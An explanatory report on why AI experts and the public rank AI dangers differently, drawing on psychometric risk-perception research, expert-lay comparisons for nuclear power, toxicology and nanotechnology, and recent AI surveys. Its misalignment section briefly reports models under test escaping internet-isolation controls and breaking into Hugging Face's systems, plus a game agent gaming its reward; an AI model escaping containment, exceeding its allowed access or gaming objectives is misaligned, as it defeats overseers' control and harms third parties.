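# Why AI experts and the public rank the dangers of AI differently

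## The three dangers and how perceived risk is measured

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies which dangers people take seriously and which features of a danger make them do so. Researchers began in the 1970s with hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and handguns, and now use the same methods to study artificial intelligence (AI). In surveys, AI researchers and the public worry about AI to different degrees and do not always rank the same danger first. Much of the disagreement concerns three dangers: misalignment, misuse and displacement.

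### Misalignment, misuse and displacement

Misalignment is the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In the extreme case, humans could lose control of it. In one harmless example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a far more serious case. In July 2026, models undergoing cybersecurity tests at OpenAI got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any human directing them to.

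Misuse is the danger that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or disinformation. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that US prosecutors accuse three men of using AI to fake the voices and images of company executives between 2024 and 2026. Employees who believed they were helping their boss with a confidential deal allegedly sent the men and their accomplices about $129 million, including nearly $5 million from a hospital in Missouri.

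Displacement is the danger that AI takes over people's work and they lose jobs or income. For example, an insurer might hand its claims to an AI agent and then not replace the clerks who leave. The clerks lose out because the system works well, without any malfunction or crime, and customers may even pay less for their insurance.

These dangers can overlap. If a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a bank and then loses control of it, the attack involves both misuse and misalignment. People answering a survey question about "an AI catastrophe" could have either in mind.

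Studies also define "AI expert" differently. Some recruit people who have published AI papers, and others recruit specialists in AI governance. Someone who designs neural networks knows a good deal about how they can go wrong but may know nothing about fraud or labor markets, and so may be close to a lay person on misuse and displacement. A result about "experts" therefore means little without the study's definition of the word.

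### How a psychometric study works

In the psychometric method, people rate many dangers on the same scales, and researchers then find which rated features go with high perceived risk. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, traces the method to a 1969 paper by Chauncey Starr, who tried to estimate from historical data how much risk society accepts for a given benefit. Starr concluded that the public tolerates roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He assumed that society had already reached about the right balance by trial and error. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues doubted this and, in a 1978 study, asked people directly.

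*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated that study with almost the same wording. It collected answers in 2013 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labor market, and kept those of 75 Americans after dropping eight people who had not read the instructions.

The researcher begins with a list of dangers, in this case 30 of them, ranging from bicycles, food coloring and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. The choice of dangers matters because the rest of the analysis describes how they differ from one another. For example, the researcher could learn little about how newness affects perceived risk from a list without any new technology.

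Next, participants rate the overall risk of each entry. Fox-Glassman and Weber told them to think of the risk of dying, to put the 30 in order, and to give the least risky a 10. Every other number was relative to that one. The instructions in *Rating the Risks*, an early study of the same kind, explain that a 12 means 1.2 times as risky as the bottom item and a 200 means 20 times as risky. In 2013 handguns came out on top with an average of 77, followed by nuclear power at 64, while food coloring and food preservatives scored 17. (A separate group of participants rated benefits instead.)

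Participants then rate every danger on seven-point scales. The nine scales of the 1978 study are now standard. The last two columns of the table give the average ratings Fox-Glassman and Weber obtained for two familiar hazards.

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Bicycles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness: do people take on the risk by choice? | voluntary | involuntary | 1.82 | 5.08 |
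| Immediacy: does death or injury come at once? | immediate | delayed | 3.14 | 4.39 |
| Knowledge of those exposed | known precisely | not known | 2.22 | 3.59 |
| Scientific knowledge | known precisely | not known | 2.29 | 2.47 |
| Control: can skill or care prevent death or serious injury? | uncontrollable | controllable | 5.42 | 2.19 |
| Newness | new | old | 6.42 | 3.73 |
| Chronic or catastrophic: does it kill people singly or in large numbers at once? | chronic | catastrophic | 2.33 | 5.97 |
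| Common or dreaded: can people think about it calmly? | common | dreaded | 1.61 | 5.28 |
| Severity: if something goes wrong, will it be fatal? | certainly not | certainly | 3.42 | 5.71 |

Four of the nine scales and the overall rating explicitly mention death. This wording suits a risk like motorcycles but fits job displacement poorly, since losing a job seldom kills anyone. A researcher who wants to put displacement and misalignment on the same map therefore has to reword the questions, which makes the results less directly comparable with older ones.

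In the fourth step, the researcher averages the ratings for each danger on each scale, which turns thousands of individual answers into a grid of 30 rows and nine columns.

Last comes factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for scales whose ratings rise and fall together. It starts from correlations, which run from −1 (one scale goes up exactly as the other goes down) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (they move in step). In the 2013 data the two knowledge scales correlated at 0.85 across the 30 hazards, and dread correlated with severity at 0.75. With so much overlap, nine numbers per hazard are more than anyone needs. Factor analysis replaces them with a few underlying scores, here two, from which it rebuilds the original ratings as closely as it can:

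$$z_{ij} \approx a_{j1} f_{i1} + a_{j2} f_{i2}$$

Here z is the rating of hazard i on scale j, rescaled so that all the scales are comparable; the two f's are the hazard's scores on the two factors; and the a's, known as loadings, show how strongly scale j correlates with each factor. A loading near 1 or −1 means that the scale and the factor are almost the same thing. The average of a factor's nine squared loadings is the share of all the variation in the ratings that the factor captures. For one factor in the 2013 data, the squares add up to 4.23, and dividing by nine gives 47 percent. The other factor captured 37 percent, so together the two captured 84 percent of the variation across the nine scales.

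Researchers name each factor by looking at which scales load on it. On the 47 percent factor, Fox-Glassman and Weber found high loadings for ignorance among those exposed (0.98), ignorance among scientists (0.85), delay (0.83) and newness (−0.88, negative only because 7 on that scale means old). Researchers call this factor **unknown risk**. It describes dangers that are new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood by science. The other factor had high loadings for gut-level dread (0.90), lack of control (−0.88, again negative because of the scale's direction), catastrophic potential (0.85) and fatal consequences (0.67). Researchers call it **dread**, a somewhat misleading name because the factor covers all these features and not just the feeling. In later studies with more scales, it also included an unfair distribution of harms and benefits.

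Researchers keep finding these two factors, but the scales that make up each one vary, so two studies that both report "dread" may have measured slightly different things. Fischhoff and colleagues originally called their factors "technological risk" and "severity". In their data, the dread and catastrophe scales loaded slightly more on technological risk, the factor that also included newness and ignorance. Alrawad, Lutfi and colleagues (2022), in *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers*, had 360 miners in Jordan and Egypt rate eight workplace hazards on nine scales. They also found a dread factor and an unknown factor, which together captured about 73 percent of the variation, but only after they dropped two scales that fitted neither factor cleanly, and immediacy loaded on the dread factor. Some researchers find a further factor, the number of people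 exposed, which Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, list among the repeated results.

### Two hazards on the map

A researcher can use the two scores to plot hazards on a map, with dread increasing from left to right and unknown risk from bottom to top. Bicycles are at the lower left because people ride them by choice, know the dangers, feel in control and think about them calmly. Slovic and colleagues place nuclear reactors at the upper right, high on both scores, next to DNA technology and radioactive waste. Nerve gas is at the lower right because it is dreaded but well known, and antibiotics are at the upper left because they are little known but not dreaded.

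X-rays also involve radiation, but the lay people and experts in *Rating the Risks* judged them more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and less dreaded than nuclear power, so radiation alone does not explain nuclear power's position. That position has also changed. By 2013 nuclear power had dropped to tenth of 30 on unknown risk, though it remained high on dread. Part of the reason, as the table shows, is that participants thought scientists understood it nearly as well as they understand bicycles.

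A hazard's place on the map helps predict how risky people think it is. Slovic and colleagues found that dread was the more important of the two factors. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. In the 2013 data, the two factors together accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in perceived risk. Hazards with higher dread scores were again rated riskier, but those with higher unknown risk scores were rated less risky. Handguns, smoking and fire fighting, for example, are well understood and ranked near the top for perceived risk. Newness therefore doesn't necessarily make a technology seem risky, and its effect on how people perceive AI should be tested using ratings of AI itself.

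Averaging also limits what the map can show. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 lay people to see whether those who saw more dread in a given hazard also saw more risk in it. Often the link was weak or absent. The correlation reached 0.20 for 13 of the 30 hazards, and the average correlation for catastrophic potential was 0.11. Careless answers would weaken these correlations, and so would agreement, because if everyone finds nuclear power dreadful, dread cannot explain why some people rate it as riskier than others do. Still, the map is much better evidence about why a group's fear varies from one danger to another than about why one person fears AI more than a neighbor does.

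### Four questions about the same danger

People can mean different things by "risk", even when the dangers are carefully mapped. Slovic and colleagues report that lay people's estimates of yearly deaths come fairly close to the technical figures, but that lay people also consider other factors when they judge "risk", whereas experts' risk ratings stay near the death counts. Surveys on AI also use at least four questions that are easy to confuse: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, how worried you are about it, and which danger worries you most.

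Technical risk assessors usually multiply likelihood by severity. The resulting score is reasonable for many purposes, but it loses information. McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026) warn in *High impact low probability events* that a single score can put a rare disaster in the same class as a frequent nuisance, even though the disaster is more severe and much harder to estimate.

People can agree that one event is worse and still worry more about another. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 21 women rated ten hypothetical accidents. Their ratings of suffering and grief followed the number of deaths, but their ratings of how worried and upset they would be followed instead how much the accident revealed about the danger. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but they learn something about every car of a model when a crash exposes its badly designed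 steering system.

An invented example shows how much results can differ between the four questions. Ten people rate their worry about each of the three AI dangers from 0 to 10. Four answer 10 for misalignment, 7 for misuse and 2 for displacement. The other six answer 1 for misalignment, 7 for misuse and 8 for displacement.

| Question | Misalignment | Misuse | Displacement | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
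| How likely is serious harm? (average) | 10% | 50% | 90% | displacement, misuse, misalignment |
| How bad would it be? (average, 0–100) | 90 | 40 | 10 | misalignment, misuse, displacement |
| How worried are you? (average, 0–10) | 4.6 | 7.0 | 5.6 | misuse, displacement, misalignment |
| Which worries you most? (number of people) | 4 | 0 | 6 | displacement, misalignment, misuse |

The same ten people's answers produce four different rankings, though nobody has been inconsistent. Misuse has the highest average worry because everyone is fairly worried about it, but it comes last when each person can name only one danger because it is everyone's second choice. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives misuse a score of 20 and the other two dangers 9 each, so a remote catastrophe gets the same score as a near-certain but modest loss. If a pollster asked the public how worried they were about each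 danger and asked experts how likely each one was, the two groups could appear to disagree even if they held the same views.

### Level and order

A group's level is how worried it is overall, and its order is how it ranks the dangers. Suppose a second group of ten answers the worry question with exactly half of each number the first group gave. Its averages are 2.3 for misalignment, 3.5 for misuse and 2.8 for displacement, so its level is much lower but its order is the same. A pollster who asked only for the top worry would get 4, 0 and 6 from both groups and miss the difference in level. A third group might swap the first group's averages for misalignment and misuse, giving 7.0 and 4.6, and keep displacement at 5.6. Its overall level would match the first group's, and a question about worry over "AI" in general might well show no gap, even though the two groups rank the dangers differently.

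Levels of perceived risk are harder to compare than rankings. As Slovic and colleagues point out, some people feel strongly but avoid the ends of a scale, while others with milder opinions use them freely. These habits raise or lower a person's ratings but mostly don't change their order.

When the 1978 study was repeated 35 years later, the order of the 30 hazards had barely changed: the rank correlation for perceived risk, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.83. The highest average risk score fell from 250 to 77, but the scale fixed only its bottom, at 10, so the drop may only mean that the earlier participants spread their numbers more widely. Participants in both studies also judged whether each hazard was acceptable as it stood, and these answers are a better guide to the overall level of concern. In 1978 half of all the answers were that a hazard should be safer, compared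 with about a quarter in 2013. Part of that drop may reflect who took part, since the original participants came from the Oregon League of Women Voters, whom Fischhoff and colleagues described as a generally liberal and environmentally minded group, and part may be because many of the hazards had become safer.

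## Earlier studies of experts and lay people on nuclear power, chemicals and other hazards

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compared how lay people and experts rated the overall risk of the 30 hazards from the 1978 study. The lay people came from three groups in Oregon: 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students, and 25 business and professional members of the Active Club, a service organization. The experts were 15 people from around the United States who worked professionally on risk assessment. The table shows how each group ranked five of the hazards, with 1 for the riskiest. Its last row shows how closely each group's ratings followed the number of Americans each hazard killed in a year.

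| | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Correlation with annual deaths | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

All four groups ranked motor vehicles among the five greatest risks. They disagreed sharply about nuclear power, which the experts ranked as less risky than bicycles, and about X-rays, which the experts ranked as much riskier than the other groups did. They disagreed less across the list as a whole. The rank correlation between the League's order and the experts' order is about 0.59, or about 0.66 without nuclear power.

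### Expected deaths and dread

The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. The estimates for handguns and commercial aviation were based on counts of actual victims, while the one for nuclear power came from uncertain inferences about accidents that had not happened. Squaring the correlations in the table shows that the death figures account for about 85 percent of the variation in the experts' risk ratings and between 25 and 38 percent of the variation in the lay groups' ratings.

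To test whether the lay groups simply didn't know the statistics, the researchers had lay people estimate the deaths from each hazard. The League members and the students estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of any hazard in an average year, but still rated it the riskiest. They feared a disastrous year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment of the time, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, excluding later cancers, and put the odds against one in the coming year at about 2 million to 1. Fear of disaster could explain most or all of the gap between lay and expert ratings of nuclear power. It explained much less of the gap for other hazards, because few of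 them can kill thousands of people at once.

The researchers could predict the League's and the students' risk ratings almost perfectly from each hazard's ratings for dread and for the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, together with the estimated deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The correlation was 0.95. None of the nine standard scales predicted the experts' risk ratings, even though the experts had filled in those scales much as the lay people had. The experts also described nuclear power as involuntary, catastrophic and dreaded, but ranked it twentieth for risk.

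These results led to the view that experts judge risk by expected deaths while lay people also weigh dread and catastrophe, a view that shaped risk research for decades. But ambiguous instructions could also explain the results. Everyone was told to think of the risk of dying, but not whether that meant deaths in a typical year or the chance of a great many deaths at once. Professional risk assessors were used to thinking in terms of typical years. If this accounts for the whole difference, the two groups answered different questions about hazards whose features they largely agreed on.

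### Whether experts are more accurate

The 15 experts included a geographer, a lawyer, an economist, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials. No one has professional knowledge of nuclear reactors, antibiotics and mountain climbing all at once, so on most of the list they were closer to well-informed amateurs. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgment in safety engineering, collects this and other objections to the early work. Much of the difference between experts and lay people came from a few hazards, and the researchers had not decided in advance which values counted as "correct".

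The best-known challenge came from Rowe and Wright (2001), whose *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* reviewed the nine empirical comparisons of experts and lay people then available. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or that they judge it more accurately. Apart from the 1979 work, none of the studies measured accuracy, so they showed only that the two groups gave different answers.

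Rowe and Wright also argued that the more recent studies did not separate the effects of expertise from those of sex, education and age. Technical experts are more often men than the general public, have more schooling, and differ in age. All of these traits are associated with differences in perceived risk, whether or not a person knows anything about the hazard. In the Oregon results, the gap between experts and lay people also depended on which lay group was used. The experts ranked nuclear power 19 places lower than the League did, but only 12 places lower than the Active Club did.

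Education may also affect accuracy. In *Dead Reckoning*, Hakes and Viscusi analyzed the beliefs of almost 500 people about how many Americans die of various causes each year. Like earlier researchers, they found that people overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. The change from overestimating to underestimating came at about 1,500 deaths a year. Better-educated people were more accurate, and there were also important differences by race and gender. Experts with doctorates could therefore do better than the public on such a test even if their specialist knowledge didn't help them.

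Studies with mismatched groups and no check on accuracy also can't show that experts are no better than lay people. In 2002 George Wright, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe ran a test that gave experts a fair chance to show their skill. Their experts were insurance underwriters, who price the risk of death for a living, and their lay people were university students. They asked both groups to estimate how often people die from various causes instead of asking them to rate "risk", which removed the ambiguity of the 1979 task. As Rae and Alexander note, the questions resembled the underwriters' daily work, and the underwriters regularly saw data that supplied the right answers.

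The underwriters did slightly better than the students on several measures. Both groups overestimated how likely people were to die of the conditions on the list and underestimated how much deadlier one condition was than another, but they put the conditions in roughly the right order.

Rae and Alexander think that expertise in judging risk requires either many comparable past events, with prompt feedback on one's estimates, or a well-understood causal mechanism. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will hold has such a mechanism. Someone who estimates the chance of an unprecedented accident often has neither, and experts in that position tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

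*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) had already described several such failures. In one experiment, people saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was to blame. Some saw a version that left out half of the main causes. They should have assigned all the cases with those causes to "all other problems", but they assigned only a small part of them. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. In another test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

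Slovic and colleagues declined to say whether experts or the public had the better estimate of the risk from nuclear power. Serious accidents were too rare, and reactors too new, for anyone to calculate the probability from the historical record. Vivid images of disaster could inflate the public's fears, but engineers could equally underestimate the risk by overlooking ways a plant could fail. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a reactor in Pennsylvania, didn't settle the matter; some people took it as proof that a catastrophic meltdown could happen, and others as proof that the safety systems worked.

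### Experts on their own field

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg criticized the 1979 conclusion on different grounds. In *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication* (1992), he objected that the early studies used small convenience samples and analyzed average ratings, although most people who cite them want to know why individuals are afraid. In *Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts* (2004), he wrote that the psychometric factors explain about 70 percent of the variation in perceived risk when researchers analyze averages, but about 20 percent when they analyze individual answers.

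That drop combines two effects, which *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* separated in a study of residents of Santiago, Chile. The factors explained less when the researchers did not average over people, and less when they tried to explain differences between people instead of differences between hazards. The two effects were about equally large. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that factors of the classic kind could explain more about individual participants than researchers had assumed. Sjöberg's 20 percent is therefore not a strong objection to using the factors to explain a whole group's ranking, because that ranking is a comparison between hazards.

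Sjöberg's criticism of the factors themselves is harder to dismiss. He argues that the early "dread" scales mostly captured how severe people thought an accident would be, and hardly measured emotion. He also found that novelty mattered little. In his survey of 469 members of the Swedish public and 49 experts on gene technology, beliefs that a technology interferes with nature or is morally wrong mattered much more. The public readily accepted medical and forensic uses of gene technology but rated genetically modified food the worst of 18 technologies. The experts were far more positive, but their perceived risk varied with their other attitudes in much the same way as the public's did. This is hard to reconcile with the view that experts consider only the number of deaths.

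Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that experts usually see about as much risk as the public, and for similar reasons. The exception is a risk that they are themselves responsible for managing, which they rate drastically lower. *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts*, from CARISMAND, a European research project on culture and disasters, describes a clear example from a 1994 study of specialists in nuclear waste and ionizing radiation. The specialists rated every hazard connected with nuclear technology as low, but they rated radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, as high as the public did.

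Nuclear waste and radon both involve radiation, so general familiarity with radiation can't explain why the specialists were calm about nuclear waste. Their responsibility for the waste might explain it. But they may also have judged both risks correctly, and radon is an established cause of lung cancer. The study can't distinguish between these explanations without an independent measure of the two risks.

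Another possibility is that calm people choose to become nuclear engineers in the first place. Sjöberg reports a survey of Swedish students aged 18 and 19 in their last year of school. Those in the science and technology programs were much less worried about nuclear technology than the others, and this gap was even larger than the one between young men and young women. Some of these students would go on to become experts, but none were experts yet. In the general population, people who know more about a hazard tend to see less risk in it, but the correlation is only about 0.2, so knowledge accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in perceived risk.

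Sjöberg's rule is about how high experts and the public rate risks, and the studies he reviews differ on whether the two groups rank them in the same order. Hygiene and safety experts in Bordeaux ranked a varied list of risks in almost the same order as the public, although they gave lower ratings. But in 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency found little agreement between its experts' ranking of environmental problems and the public's, and a follow-up three years later gave virtually the same result. Sjöberg suspects that the French experts knew less about the particular risks on their list. The Bordeaux result also doesn't fit his later rule very well, unless those experts felt responsible for everything they rated.

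### Toxicologists and nanotechnologists

If responsibility matters, experts in the same science should disagree when they have different jobs. In *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked members of the Society of Toxicology and a sample of the public the same questions about how chemicals harm people. The two groups' answers differed widely. For instance, toxicologists thought in terms of dose, while many lay people regarded even a small exposure to a toxic substance as harmful.

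But the toxicologists were also divided among themselves. Those who worked in industry thought chemicals were less harmful than their colleagues in universities and government did. Toxicologists as a whole were sharply split over whether animal studies, on which many safety limits rest, can predict a chemical's effect on human health. Neil and colleagues concluded that controversies over chemicals may stem as much from the limits of the science and disagreements among experts as from public misconceptions. The survey doesn't show which side was right, or whether working in industry changes toxicologists' views or industry attracts those who already think chemicals are fairly safe.

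Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter, let researchers study how people judge a technology with almost no record of harm. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) presented 375 lay people and 46 experts with short descriptions of 20 nanotechnology applications, along with three other hazards. The lay people saw more risk than the experts did, but both groups thought asbestos much riskier than the nanotechnology applications. In both groups, the applications with higher average risk ratings also tended to seem more dreadful and to inspire less trust in the government agencies in charge of them.

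Dread was related to the nanotechnology experts' ratings, which contradicts the 1979 finding that it was unrelated to experts' ratings. The nanotechnology result comes from a convenience sample of only 46 experts, so it is weak evidence on its own. A plausible reason for the difference is that the 1979 experts could draw on death statistics, at least from memory. The nanotechnology experts had no such statistics, so they had to judge by the nature of the applications and how much they trusted the regulators.

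In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007) put identically worded questions to 1,015 American adults and 363 nanotechnology researchers whose papers were frequently cited. The public was more concerned about five of seven possible drawbacks of nanotechnology: loss of privacy, loss of jobs, use by terrorists, an arms race and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more concerned about the other two, pollution and new health problems.

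Scheufele and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that scientists and regulators had been debating the toxicity of tiny particles for some time, while newspapers had paid little attention. Most people therefore did not have these dangers in mind. The researchers add that the scientists are not necessarily right. Still, the survey shows that experts can be less worried than the public about a technology in general but more worried about particular dangers they are well placed to understand.

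The choice of experts matters here too. Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, surveyed 404 specialists in the United States and Canada who develop nanomaterials, study their effects on health and the environment, or assess and regulate them in government.

| | Developers | Health and environment researchers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits greatly outweigh risks | 61% | 44% | 28% |
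| Don't know | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| Share of men | 89% | 60% | 65% |

Developers saw the least risk and regulators the most, though the difference between regulators and health and environment researchers on the overall question about risks and benefits was not statistically significant. The developers were also the least likely to answer "don't know". The health and environment researchers were less sure than the developers even though nearly all of them have doctorates and do research, which suggests that knowing less about the materials does not fully explain the doubt.

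Beaudrie and colleagues found that three attitudes helped predict how much risk an expert saw: whether they thought nanomaterials posed new kinds of risk, how risky they considered technologies in general, and how much they favored precautionary regulation. Rowe and Wright's objection applies here too. As the last row of the table shows, developers were much more often men, so job titles may not account for all of the gap between them and the others.

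### What to expect of AI researchers

AI researchers resemble the nanotechnology experts more than the 15 risk assessors of 1979, because they have no count of annual deaths to go by. Such a count would be a poor measure anyway, and not only of displacement. It would put the Hugging Face break-in at zero, for example, because nobody died. Court cases and fraud losses provide a partial record of misuse, but they are little help in judging attacks that nobody has yet tried.

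If the 1979 experts ignored dread because they had mortality figures, AI researchers should be less able to ignore it. Their rankings should then depend on some of the same features as the public's, such as how uncontrollable or catastrophic a danger seems. They should also disagree a good deal with one another, partly because of the jobs they hold. Evidence from toxicology and nanotechnology suggests that people who build AI systems would see the least risk and people who test or regulate those systems would see more. Surveys that define "AI expert" differently could therefore reach different results without any of them being mistaken.

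The earlier studies suggest opposite predictions about misalignment. By Sjöberg's rule, AI developers should rate the danger well below the public does, because controlling AI systems is their job. They should be closer to the public on job displacement, which nobody in an AI laboratory is responsible for preventing. But misalignment also resembles the toxicity of nanoparticles in 2007, because specialists had debated it long before most other people heard of it. That similarity suggests researchers should rate misalignment higher than the public does and be less concerned about lost jobs. Both effects could occur in the same survey and partly cancel out, making researchers and the public appear to agree.

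The findings on Swedish school students are a reason for caution in explaining why groups disagree about AI. People who expect AI to go well may be more inclined to build it, and people who fear it may be more inclined to study its safety, so a gap between developers and safety researchers may not come from anything they learned on the job. A raw gap between AI researchers and the public should not be read as an effect of knowledge either, because the researchers are mostly men with advanced degrees. A fairer comparison would be with members of the public of similar sex, age and education.

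How people rank risks will also depend heavily on whether a survey asks how large a risk is or how urgently someone should reduce it. Sjöberg had 157 people rate 43 risks and compared the average answers. The judged size of a risk followed its probability almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.97. The demand for reducing a risk followed the severity of its consequences (0.81) and was almost unrelated to its probability (0.09). If AI researchers and the public answer as Sjöberg's respondents did, a group could call a catastrophe from misalignment a small risk because it seems unlikely, and still rank it first among the dangers to prevent.

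## What each group puts first when surveyed alone

Americans' most common fear about AI is that it will take jobs, while specialists in AI risk most often name weapons and cyberattacks. These findings come from separate surveys that asked different questions, so they are weak evidence of how the two groups would rank the same list of dangers.

### Americans and job loss

From June 22 to 28, 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 3,488 US adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Fifty-two percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the exact survey questions.

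The question names no particular danger, so it measures only the level of concern. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37 percent of respondents were more concerned than excited in 2021. Almost all of the increase since then came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share rose from 38 to 52 percent. The overall share has hardly changed since, but between 2024 and 2026 the share rose from 39 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 56 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

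Pew also asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024, and 5 percent expected more. People can expect job losses without worrying much about them. Americans aged 65 and over were the age group most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI (59 percent) but the least likely to expect fewer jobs (63 percent), so expected job losses can't fully explain why older people are concerned.

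A survey has to offer several dangers to show which one the public puts first. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, did this in the first round of a survey series called the Anthropic Public Record. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*, the pollster YouGov ran the survey online in November and December 2025, with 51,993 people aged 16 and older from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

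Job loss was the most common fear in every state, held by 64 percent of Americans. Cognitive dependency, the fear that people will rely on AI so much that they stop thinking for themselves, came second at 56 percent, so any fear of misalignment or extinction came third at best. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so people could hold more than one fear. A tally like this counts mild and intense worry equally, so a danger that frightens a minority intensely can rank low.

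The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the eight-point gap between the two leading fears, but its size doesn't correct for poorly chosen questions or for differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how the public sees AI. Still, its result fits Pew's findings, since McClain and Park report that job loss was already one of the main reasons for Americans' concern in 2021. Both organizations surveyed only Americans, and people in countries with different labor markets or more generous unemployment benefits might rank the dangers differently.

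### A panel of 272 risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent ranking by experts. The ranking comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

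Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts on the harms of AI, who needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. Most worked at universities or other research organizations, and only nine worked at a company developing the most advanced AI. The nanotechnology surveys suggest that such a group would see more risk than developers would. Some participants also nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

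The panel considered 24 risks. For each one, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. Experts did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments do nothing new about AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers then calculated an average severity for each risk:

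$$\text{severity} = 1p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + 4p_4 + 5p_5$$

Here p₁ is the probability of negligible harm and p₅ the probability of catastrophe. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 percent, which scores 2.55. The table shows the five highest-scoring risks under business as usual.

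| Risk | Severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth on severity, so their order means very little. The probabilities of catastrophe differ more, but even there the confidence intervals overlap.

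Weapons and cyberattacks are a form of misuse, but the other four entries don't correspond neatly to misalignment, misuse or displacement. "Dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception and hacking that could cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or accidents. An expert who fears an AI system escaping human control could rate this entry highly, and so could one who fears terrorists using AI to design a virus. "Competitive dynamics" means an AI race that tempts companies or countries to release unsafe systems, which could make both misuse and misalignment more likely.

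### Misalignment and unemployment in the panel's ratings

Neither misalignment nor "inequality and unemployment", the entry closest to displacement, is among the five most severe risks, even though the experts gave misalignment a fairly high probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report that this probability fell by 8 points, to 9 percent, when experts assumed pragmatic mitigations, so it was about 17 percent under business as usual. That is well above the figure for false information and close to the one for competitive dynamics. Since misalignment still scored no higher than false information on severity, the experts must have expected it to do less harm in cases short of catastrophe.

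An average of 17 percent could also come from a split panel, for example if a fifth of the experts said 65 percent and the rest said 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and that misalignment was among the most disputed risks. Some panelists thought a catastrophe was unlikely but could happen very quickly, while others thought current types of AI could not have goals of their own. The panel finished its work eight months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so its ratings don't reflect that incident.

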